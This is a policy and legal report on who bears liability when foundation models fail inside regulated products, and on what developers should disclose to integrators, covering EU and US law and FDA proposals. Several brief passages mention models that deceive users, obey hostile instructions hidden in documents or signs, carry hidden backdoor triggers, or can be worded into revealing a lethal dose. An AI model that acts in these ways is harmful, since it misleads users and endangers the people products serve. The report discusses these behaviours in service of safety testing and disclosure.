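A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within its control. Software that another company supplies counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer consents to its supply. The European Union gives the example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company. If the app is defective, the television maker is liable alongside the app maker, even if the defect appeared after the sale.

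A similar case arises when a developer changes a hosted model overnight. The robot maker probably accepted terms that let the developer change the model, even if it never agreed to that particular change. However, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, so if the robot's owner connects a different model through an open interface, the robot maker may not be liable for that model's mistakes.

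The manufacturer also cannot use the defence if the product lacked an update it needed to stay safe and the manufacturer could have supplied one. An integrator that freezes a model to preserve the product's approval may therefore be liable if attackers later find a way to misuse that version.

Claims expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years. If a manufacturer replaced the foundation model every two years and each replacement counted as substantial, the ten-year period would end ten years after the last replacement.

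### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the defendant may have to compile new documents to explain it. The defendant cannot refuse solely because the evidence contains trade secrets, but the court can protect them by limiting who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

The order covers only evidence that the defendant has. A claimant who sues the integrator alone will not get the developer's training records this way, because the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so claimants have good reason to sue both companies. The Directive lets a defendant get evidence only from the claimant, so the integrator cannot use it to get evidence from the developer. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their supply contracts give them access to the information they may need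 to defend a claim.

Courts must presume that a product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A product that lacks legally required logging falls under the second point. A further presumption applies when a case is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The European Union names machine learning as one source of such complexity, and says that claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from the presumption.

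Defendants can rebut all these presumptions, but an integrator with little evidence from its supplier will find this difficult. It can present its own tests and show that its safeguards worked, but may be unable to explain why the model misread a scene. Whether the integrator has to pay could depend on evidence that the regulator never asked for.

### Recovering the money from the other company

Under national law, a company that has compensated the injured person can claim a contribution from any other company liable for the same damage. The Directive bars contracts from limiting what the injured person can claim, but it doesn't invalidate liability caps and indemnities between the companies. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the integrator could pay the full compensation and recover no more than that from the developer.

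An integrator that compensates an injured person cannot recover the money from a software supplier that is a micro or small enterprise if the integrator waived that right in the contract. The leading model developers are far too large to qualify for this protection. The Directive does not specify whether a large developer can obtain the same waiver, so national courts may have to decide.

### Open-source models

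The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a robot maker builds such software into its product, the maker alone is liable for the software's defects.

It is less clear whether this exemption covers openly published weights from a large company. Uploading software to a public repository does not by itself count as selling it, but the exemption ends if the company uploads it as part of its business, as shown by charging a price or collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. The European Union also describes open-source licences as letting anyone run, change and share the software freely. Meta's Llama 4 policy, which forbids use in transport and heavy machinery, does not fit that description well. An injured person would have an argument against Meta, though Meta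 could reply that it never placed a component for robots on the market.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no publicly known progress.

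Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed the new law on 8 October and that it was published on 27 October. It also reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027.

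These delays matter because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. Until a country passes its new law, its courts will apply the old one, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as they can. National laws may also differ in detail. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed a test for the presumption in complex cases that is easier to meet than "excessive difficulties". This may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

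The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who sue over someone's fault in developing or using AI, including for harm that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the factory with the crushed goods has to rely on its contracts and on national fault law, without the new rules on evidence.

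Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October 2026 debate in which Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mostly sets duties for companies and leaves compensation to other laws.

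### The component-part rule in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 5 makes the supplier of a component liable in two situations:

- The component itself was defective and caused the harm.
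- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A supplier that only sells a sound part is not liable just because the buyer used it badly. A maker of ordinary switches does not have to study every machine that might contain one. As in Europe, it is unclear what counts as a defect in a general-purpose model, since it is meant for any task. A developer that helped adapt its model to a particular robot could also be liable. This discourages developers from giving engineering help that would make a product safer, because that help increases their legal exposure.

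### Google's role in the Garcia case

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to a language model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its founders, and Google, where the founders had previously developed language models.

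Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claims against it. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision did not establish what Google had done.

The court distinguished between supplying technology and merely having similar technology. If Character Technologies had only used ideas that Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. But the court let the claim continue because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the underlying model was first built at Google.

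For substantial participation, the court relied on the allegation that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing and specialised chips. It contrasted this with an earlier case about car seats, where designing the seats with the carmaker had not been enough. The comparison could worry developers that also provide the computers their customers' products run on.

The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the app maker's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of such models and to services tailored to the app maker's needs. Ordinary services offered to everyone would not have counted as substantial help.

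ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* quoted Google as strongly disagreeing and denying that it created, designed or managed the app. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether Google supplied a component or whether the component was defective. The judge's order allowing the lawsuit shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but it binds no other court. Google's alleged ties to the app maker were also far closer than those between a developer and an ordinary customer.

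### When FDA approval blocks a claim

Federal law prevents states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. The effect on injured patients depends on the device's route to market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a pacemaker lead cleared through a 510(k). The Supreme Court let her claims continue because a 510(k) mainly checks whether a device is equivalent to an older one and does not impose a particular design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, for which the FDA reviews safety and effectiveness in detail, and after which the manufacturer needs permission to make changes that affect safety. The Court held that federal law blocked state claims demanding a safer design or a different warning for such a device. Patients can still sue if the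 manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

UpDoc's insulin software reached the market through a 510(k), so under *Lohr* an injured patient could generally sue under state law. The maker of a riskier device with premarket approval would have much stronger protection from such suits. The developer of a model inside that device might share this protection, because the federal definition of a device includes its components.

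The protection would be less certain if the developer had changed the model. The patient could argue that the device no longer matched the version the FDA had approved, and that the manufacturer had therefore broken a federal requirement. Version pinning therefore helps the manufacturer in court as well as with the regulator. Home robots do not need FDA approval, so their makers cannot use this defence.

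### How Congress protected implant suppliers

Lawsuits can drive suppliers out of a market even when the suppliers win. A company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon bought from DuPont. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, hundreds of patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases, but its defence cost tens of millions of dollars, and it stopped supplying materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers also withdrew.

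Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, under which a company that supplies only raw materials or component parts for implants can get a claim against it dismissed early. A supplier remains liable if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet the contract or agreed specifications. After a judgment against the manufacturer, a court can bring a negligent supplier back into the case, for example if the patient cannot collect the full amount from the manufacturer.

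The Act covers only implants, so it does not protect the suppliers of models for insulin apps or robots. It is also an imperfect precedent, because a developer can change a hosted model after delivery and may know far more about its faults than the buyer does, whereas Teflon stayed the same and the buyer could test it. The exception for missed specifications would also have little effect if developers continued to sell models "as is".

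### Proposed and new US laws

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with the companies that deploy their systems. The RISE Act, a Senate bill that Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from certain claims when professionals such as doctors use their AI, but only if the developers publish information about the model and its known failures.

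Since January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability in California by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still argue that another company was at fault. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties were pushing to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The senators were mainly concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents, so a law written for that purpose might not help someone injured by a robot.

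### One accident under both systems

A home robot uses a hosted model to interpret its surroundings. The model's developer updates it without notice. The next day, the robot mistakes a visitor kneeling on the floor for a footstool and sets down a pan of hot soup, burning the visitor. The robot has no separate sensor that would have detected a person.

**In the EU**, this example assumes that the country has adopted the Directive and that the robot went on sale after 8 December 2026. The visitor sues both companies. The robot maker cannot use the defence that the defect arose after the sale, because it consented to the hosted service. The visitor can argue that the robot obviously malfunctioned, so the court should presume a defect. The developer will say that the missing sensor was the real cause, but it must prove this, and the robot maker can answer that the robot worked safely before the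 update. If the court finds both the robot and the model defective, either company may have to pay the full amount.

**In the United States**, the visitor has a good claim against the robot maker, since a person sensor would be a practical and safer design. The claim against the developer is weaker. The visitor has to show either that the updated model was itself defective or that the developer substantially participated in integrating it, and selling access on standard terms would probably not count as substantial participation. The visitor can demand documents from the developer even without suing it, and might learn from them what the update changed. In many states, each company pays only its own share of some or all of the damages.

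The table changes one fact at a time.

| Changed fact | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The robot maker chose and installed the update | The robot maker is liable; so is the developer if the new version was defective | The robot maker's testing becomes the main issue, and the claim against the developer gets weaker |
| The owner connected another model without the robot maker's consent | The robot maker may escape; the other model's developer may be liable | The robot maker can blame the alteration, unless it should have foreseen and prevented the danger |
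| The developer knew of the flaw and told nobody | It is liable only if the model was defective, but its own records help to prove that | The developer faces stronger claims for negligence and failure to warn, and perhaps punitive damages |
| The developer warned the robot maker, which ignored it | Both may still owe the visitor compensation, but the robot maker has a weaker claim for contribution | The robot maker is more exposed, and the warning may protect the developer |
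| The licence barred use in home robots | The ban does not bind the visitor, but helps the developer to argue that the robot's design was at fault | The ban helps the developer to argue that it did not foresee this use and took no part in the integration |

The developer's knowledge matters more in the United States, because negligence claims depend on what a company knew or should have known. In Europe it may mainly affect how the two companies split the compensation.

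The licence's ban on use in home robots would help the developer less if its own staff or marketing had encouraged that use. A robot maker that ignored the ban would also have broken its contract, so the developer could try to recover from the robot maker any compensation it had to pay.

### Three ways to divide the cost

**The integrator alone could pay.** Developers write their standard contracts to achieve this, and Google defended itself along similar lines in Garcia. Congress chose a similar rule for implants. Making the integrator alone pay gives it good reason to test carefully and keeps developers willing to sell.

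If only the integrator pays, faults that only the developer can repair may go unrepaired. Suppose 50 robot makers use the same model, and one flaw costs each of them €100,000 a year in compensation. A repair costing the developer €1 million would save the robot makers €5 million a year between them. No single robot maker would pay that much for it, and the 50 may not know that they share the problem. The developer would lose money only if customers left. People injured by a bankrupt integrator's product would get little or nothing, and small integrators might be unable to buy insurance.

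The Directive makes both the product's manufacturer and the model's developer liable, and the AI LEAD Act would bring US law closer to this approach. The Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament also want developers to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Holding both companies liable gives the developer a financial reason to repair the shared flaw and gives the injured person two companies to collect from.

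In practice, contract terms may weaken the developer's incentive. If the injured person collects all the damages from a solvent robot maker, a contractual cap could leave the developer paying very little. The developer is exposed to the full damages only if the injured person sues it directly or the robot maker can't pay, and even then the developer may be able to claim the money back under an indemnity.

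Joint liability could also lead some developers to stop supplying models. DuPont left the implant market because its likely legal costs far exceeded its revenue from implants, and a developer that earns two cents an answer might leave the market for insulin apps for the same reason. Google barred medical uses of its Gemini API long before the Directive applied, so developers may avoid such markets whatever the liability rules. A company that sells only driving models or robot models can't easily leave its market, so it would more likely raise prices.

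One proposal is that **the developer pays when it withheld information**, but this has few public supporters in its pure form. The RISE Act comes closest, because developers would lose their protection if they did not disclose known failures. Under a related rule in the Directive, a court presumes a defect if a defendant does not disclose required evidence, but this rule applies only after an accident.

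The approach makes it cheaper for the developer to warn its customers than to stay silent. It need not drive developers away, because they can avoid most of the extra liability by sharing test results they already have. But a developer that pays only for flaws it knew about could protect itself by testing less, so a court would need to ask what a careful developer would have found, as in an ordinary negligence claim. A developer could also hide an important warning in hundreds of pages, so the rule should reward only information that an integrator can use.

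The second and third approaches can be combined. Both companies would owe the injured person full compensation, but the developer would bear more of the cost if it had failed to disclose a known flaw or changed a pinned model without notice. The integrator would bear more if it had ignored a warning or left out an obvious safeguard. European national laws on contribution may already allow courts to divide the cost this way, unless the contract between the two companies has settled the matter.

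## What developers should disclose to integrators

An integrator can guard against a model's faults only if it knows about them, but neither standard contracts nor most product laws require the developer to report them. The FDA is considering the most concrete proposal for improving this, under which developers would send confidential files about their foundation models to the agency rather than to their customers.

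### The FDA's master file proposal

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks for views on a "foundation model device master file". A developer would submit one voluntarily, and the agency would keep the contents confidential, but submitting the file would not get the model itself authorised. With the developer's permission, the maker of the insulin app could refer to the file in its FDA application, and reviewers would read the two together.

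According to Hall Render, the FDA suggests that a file could cover:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data;
- the uses the developer supports, the model's limitations and the ways it fails;
- results on health-related benchmarks, and performance for different groups of patients;
- the model's safeguards;
- the developer's commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

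Covington notes that developers could supply this information through model cards, which many of them already write. Companies that host other developers' models could usefully file too, because some faults, such as the routing error that affected Claude, arise in the systems that run a model.

Suppliers of materials and parts already use device master files. Suppose a company makes silicone for pacemaker leads and keeps its recipe secret. It sends the recipe and its toxicity tests to the FDA, then gives each pacemaker maker a letter that allows the agency to consult the file. The FDA does not approve the file, but reads it when a device application refers to it. Under the rules for premarket approval, the agency returns a file that no applicant has referred to within five years. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive a similar example from drug regulation, in which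 the maker of a gel capsule tells the FDA the capsule's ingredients without telling the drug company. Innolitics, a consultancy, says that as early as 2024 it asked FDA staff about a model used as a component of another company's device, and they suggested the master file programme.

One file could serve many devices. The law firm WSGR sees efficiency as the main benefit, because reviewers could rely on one consistent set of information and device makers would not have to reproduce facts they may not have.

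A hosted model is harder to describe in a file than silicone, because it can change the day after its developer submits the paperwork. US drug rules require the holder of a drug master file to notify every company authorised to refer to it when the contents change. For changes to models, the FDA's list includes only the update commitments the developer is willing to make. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

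The proposal also helps the regulator more than the integrator, who never sees the file. Suppose the file records that the model tends to confuse the two glucose units when patients write in Spanish. An FDA reviewer could ask the app's maker how it prevents this error. But the maker would learn of the problem only after designing and testing the app, and might never learn of it if the reviewer overlooked the entry. The proposal would work better if developers gave device makers the sections on limitations and failures, and kept only the architecture and the details of the data confidential.

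Doctors and patients would learn nothing from a confidential file. Stanford's Chaudhari told MedTech Dive that little public information supports companies' claims about foundation models that have gone through the FDA, and that outsiders have to rely on the agency's summary statements. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, a set of principles from the British, US and Canadian regulators, encourages device makers to describe the training and test data to users, but makers can't pass on descriptions that developers haven't given them.

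### Why a developer might not file

The FDA worries that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and in Question 25 of its paper it asks what would make a voluntary file useful. The maker of the insulin app in the earlier example pays the model developer $24,000 a year. If a master file cost $1 million a year to prepare and keep current, the developer would need 42 such customers to cover that cost. The file could also hurt the developer in court, where a record of a known flaw would help a patient argue that the developer should have fixed it or warned people.

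Innolitics is more hopeful, arguing that developers who publish such information make their customers' devices easier to clear and could stand out from competitors. Innolitics sells regulatory help to those customers, so it would benefit from the disclosure it recommends, but its argument is plausible for developers that sell mainly to businesses. The FDA could strengthen the incentive by asking device makers for more testing when a device's model has no file. Makers would then prefer developers that had filed, and might pay extra for their models. Fifty makers paying $20,000 each would cover the $1 million.

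Trade groups whose members include model developers have given the FDA some idea of what the industry would accept. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants evaluations of finished devices to identify where a system performs reliably, where it does not and what remains uncertain. A device maker could hardly provide this for a bought-in model without the developer's help. CTA, the US consumer technology association, told the FDA in 2025 that it represents several leading developers of foundation models. In a separate letter that predates the discussion paper, CTA asked the agency to check whether existing oversight already covers generative AI devices and to avoid overly restrictive requirements. That request is compatible with a voluntary file but probably not with a compulsory one. Neither group has committed any developer to filing.

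### What developers publish now

With each major model, leading developers release a system card, a long public report on the model's tests and safeguards. The cards from OpenAI and Anthropic focus on dangers common to every use of the model. They report, for example, whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks, deceives users, or obeys hostile instructions hidden in a document.

Some of this is useful supplier evidence. A robot maker can use the results on hidden instructions to judge whether a printed sign might redirect its robot. The results on unnecessary refusals matter to anyone building a voice assistant for a car.

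System cards are less useful for showing that a model does a particular job well enough. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI created with 262 physicians. The physicians wrote the grading criteria, but another OpenAI model applied them. The maker of the insulin app could not simply submit those scores under the FDA's proposed approach, which calls for independent graders and tests of the finished device.

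The cards also tend to give integrators only a few general sentences about the training data. They seldom state how long the developer will support the version, and they cannot include failures that customers discover after release. Google DeepMind's cards for its robot models, discussed earlier, come closer to what an engineer needs.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a much wider range of subjects. Behind its average of about 41 points out of 100, the scores of individual companies varied widely:

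| Developer | Score |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, whose terms for regulated products were compared earlier, all scored below 50 on the index. But an integrator should not choose a model by its score alone, because the index also gives credit for disclosures, such as energy use, that have little to do with whether a robot is safe.

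### What to disclose, and to whom

Developers could meet most of an integrator's needs by disclosing seven kinds of information. Each kind should go to the smallest audience that can use it, because publishing some kinds carries risks.

| Disclosure | Certification question it answers | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identity | Is the model in the product the one that somebody tested? | The public |
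| Known failures | Which hazards must the product guard against? | The public for general weaknesses; the integrator for detailed failures; the regulator only for working attacks that nobody has fixed |
| Test results with conditions | Which of the developer's results still hold in this product? | The public for a summary; the integrator for methods and failed cases |
| Data provenance and overlap with test sets | Did training cover the product's conditions, and are the test cases new to the model? | The public for data types, cut-off date and overlap with published tests; the regulator only for detailed sources |
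| Intended and excluded uses | Did the developer design and test the model for anything like this use? | The public |
| Change notice and support period | How long will the evidence describe the product, and how long will the model run? | The public for support dates; the integrator for advance notice and details of each change |
| Incident reports | Has the same model already failed in another product? | The integrator for anonymised reports; the regulator only for companies' names |

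For downloaded weights, the developer can identify each version by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. For a hosted model, the identifier should also change when the host compresses the weights or replaces a filter, because either can change the answers. Regulators also need the identifier, because if two insulin apps make the same mistake and neither incident report identifies the model, nobody may notice that both apps use the same one.

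Developers can reasonably object to publishing every known failure, because anyone could use a wording that makes a medical assistant reveal a lethal dose. Software companies usually report such flaws to the people who must repair them before telling the public. This is harder with models, because a repair may take months or never fully work, and details shared with thousands of customers will not stay secret for long. But integrators often don't need the exact wording. If the developer warns that the model ignores its dose limits when users pose as doctors, the integrator can add a limit that the model cannot override.

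A useful test result includes the number of cases, the instructions and settings, who judged the answers, and what happened in the failed cases. If a developer reports that its model read 99% of glucose tables correctly, the app's maker needs to know whether the other 1% were blank answers, which are inconvenient, or wrong numbers presented as correct. It also needs to know whether the tables looked like those its patients will send. Innolitics reports that the FDA has identified two problems with public benchmarks besides contamination: they may not represent real patients, and they can become saturated, meaning that nearly every model scores too well for the results to distinguish between them.

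Developers most often invoke trade secrets when customers ask about training data. The choice and mix of data can be a competitive advantage, and a full list of sources may invite copyright claims. But much of what an integrator needs is not especially sensitive. If the developer states when it stopped collecting training data, the app's maker can write its tests from patient records created after that date and be fairly confident that the model has not seen them. The maker might also ask whether the data included spoken reports from older patients, which the developer could answer without revealing its sources.

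Developers can give a detailed source list to the regulator alone, for example in an FDA master file. EASA's approach would require more disclosure for an aircraft, because the integrator uses the model's documentation to take credit for training objectives. Some integrators will therefore need more than the table allows, under a stricter confidentiality agreement.

In the earlier example of a retired model, the insulin app's maker needed nine or ten months to test a replacement and get an FDA decision, so a developer that wants such customers should promise at least a year's **notice**. It could make an exception for urgent safety repairs if it told integrators immediately what it had changed.

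A developer can share incident reports only if integrators tell it about failures, and some will resist for fear that competitors will recognise them. The developer can remove names and describe only the model version, the kind of input and the resulting error. If a product is the only one of its kind on the market, readers may still recognise it, and the regulator could then decide what other integrators should be told.

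A developer can write most of this information once per version and give every customer the same document, which limits the cost of serving thousands of customers. Investigations of individual failures have to be done case by case, so the developer could charge for them or limit them to customers that have declared a regulated product. Integrators can ask for this information before a law requires it. Hall Render advises companies that rely on third-party models to review their contracts for version control, audit rights, notice of updates and incident response.

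### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. US law already requires one from makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet, and it must include commercial and open-source software. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. CycloneDX, a format from the security organisation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023, and the Linux Foundation's SPDX format added AI and dataset profiles in 2024. SPDX has fields for a model's limitations, training and safety risk assessment.

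These lists are most useful when somebody discovers a problem after sale. If researchers find that an open model contains a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, a robot maker could search its records for every product that uses the model or a fine-tuned version of it. Without those records, the robot maker might not know that the navigation software it bought from a supplier was built on that model.

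OWASP also has a tool that drafts AI bills of materials automatically. It takes information from a model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, and scores how complete the resulting list is. The tool can use only what the developer has written there, so it helps show what is missing but cannot supply it. Even a complete list would be weak evidence of safety, because a model trained on well-documented data can still misread a glucose value. However, a standard format for version identity and data provenance would save integrators from comparing documents that every developer arranges differently.

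### One assessment for many products

An independent laboratory could assess a model once and let many integrators use the results. Suppose 50 makers of medical apps each test whether the same model correctly extracts facts from 30,000 patient reports. If a clinician takes one minute to check each report, the 50 tests will take 25,000 hours in total, whereas a laboratory could do a single test in 500 hours.

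According to WSGR, the FDA is asking whether outside organisations could do more than maintain test sets, for example by carrying out parts of the testing, judging the answers or developing tools for the agency to qualify. The FDA mentions two existing programmes as possible analogues. In one, accredited laboratories test devices against recognised standards. In the other, the agency qualifies a measuring tool for a stated purpose, and device makers can then use it without proving again that it works. Neither programme currently covers the competence of generative AI.

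Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across applications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants industry and standards bodies to help the FDA develop the evaluation standards. The industry group AdvaMed has opposed outside laboratories for a related task, the continuing evaluation of AI devices. 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation* reports AdvaMed's concern that these laboratories would duplicate the FDA's work, raise costs and put data and intellectual property at risk. Duplication is a fair objection if every device maker has to pay a laboratory on top of its existing tests, but it is less persuasive if one assessment of the model replaces some of the tests that 50 companies would otherwise run.

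It is uncertain how many product tests a laboratory's certificate for a model can replace. A model that passes a general medical exam may still fail inside an app with different instructions, and the certificate could lead the app's maker to test less carefully. The laboratory should concentrate on properties likely to carry over between products, such as whether the host runs the stated version and whether published test questions appear in the training data. It could also measure extraction errors, but only under stated instructions, and each maker would need to repeat part of the test in its own product. This would resemble the partial credit the FAA gives for reusable software components.

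The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) uses the FDA's oversight of drugs and devices as a template for regulating foundation models themselves. Direct oversight would give a regulator access to the developer's records even if no customer asked for them. It could not establish that a general-purpose model is safe for every use, from insulin dosing to braking, so integrators would still have to show that their own use is safe.

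### Evidence written for a safety case

A safety case needs claims that are narrow enough to check, and developers rarely write their documents that way. The developer could instead supply claims with the evidence, assumptions and limits already attached, in the manner of a safety manual. For a model that records what patients report, one entry might read as follows:

| Part of the entry | Example |
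|---|---|
| Claim | The model records a glucose value wrongly in fewer than one in 1,000 reports |
| Conditions | Typed English, one reading per report, the developer's standard instructions, one named version |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent reports with no error, checked by people outside the company |
| What the integrator must confirm | Its patients' reports resemble the test reports, and its own instructions do not change the result |
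| Not covered | Speech, other languages, several readings in one message |

The app's maker can place this entry directly in its safety case and see what it still has to test. If its patients speak to the app in Mandarin, the entry is almost no use as evidence, but the maker learns this before relying on the number. The entry also shows that the developer's evidence falls short of the one-in-10,000 target discussed earlier, so the maker would have to run a larger test or add a confirmation step.

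One method for making this kind of argument is AMLAS, which a University of York team published in 2021. It has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, with evidence for each. Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden used it to write a complete safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their work is a helpful example of the format, but their task was easier than it would be for a foundation model because they defined one narrow use and trained the detector on data they had generated themselves. For a licensed language model, the developer and integrator would have to write the argument together, and the integrator would need to find where the developer's assumptions do not hold in its product.

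Such packages cost more to prepare than a system card, so developers are unlikely to produce them for every use. They could start with functions that many regulated products share, such as extracting numbers from speech or recognising when a person has asked the machine to stop.

### If developers ban regulated uses instead

A developer can avoid this work by forbidding the use of its model in regulated products, as Google's terms already do for medical devices built on the Gemini API. A law that required disclosure only from developers that permit such use would give them more reason to forbid it. Integrators would then have fewer models to choose from, and some might secretly use a forbidden one, without any evidence from its supplier.

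Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring basic disclosures for every commercially supplied general-purpose model, whatever its terms allow. Version identity, support dates, general weaknesses and excluded uses cost little to publish and are useful to ordinary customers too. A developer that banned use in certified products would still have to disclose them, so it would gain less from the ban. In the EU, Annex XII of the AI Act already requires some of this information, but not support dates or notice of changes. Developers could still charge integrators that have declared their product for detailed failures, test methods and incident reports, and the price could reflect the developer's legal risk.

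Some developers would still leave this market. A specialist that sells only driving or medical models might then take their customers and document its model more thoroughly, because all its customers need certification. But its model may be less capable, and it can injure more people than the model it replaced, even with better documentation. Regulators would need to compare how the products perform before treating the better-documented one as safer.

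The basic public disclosures matter most for openly published weights, because a company that downloads a model may have no contract through which to ask for more. The developer could warn such integrators without having to find them by keeping a public page that lists known faults by version and lets readers subscribe to updates.
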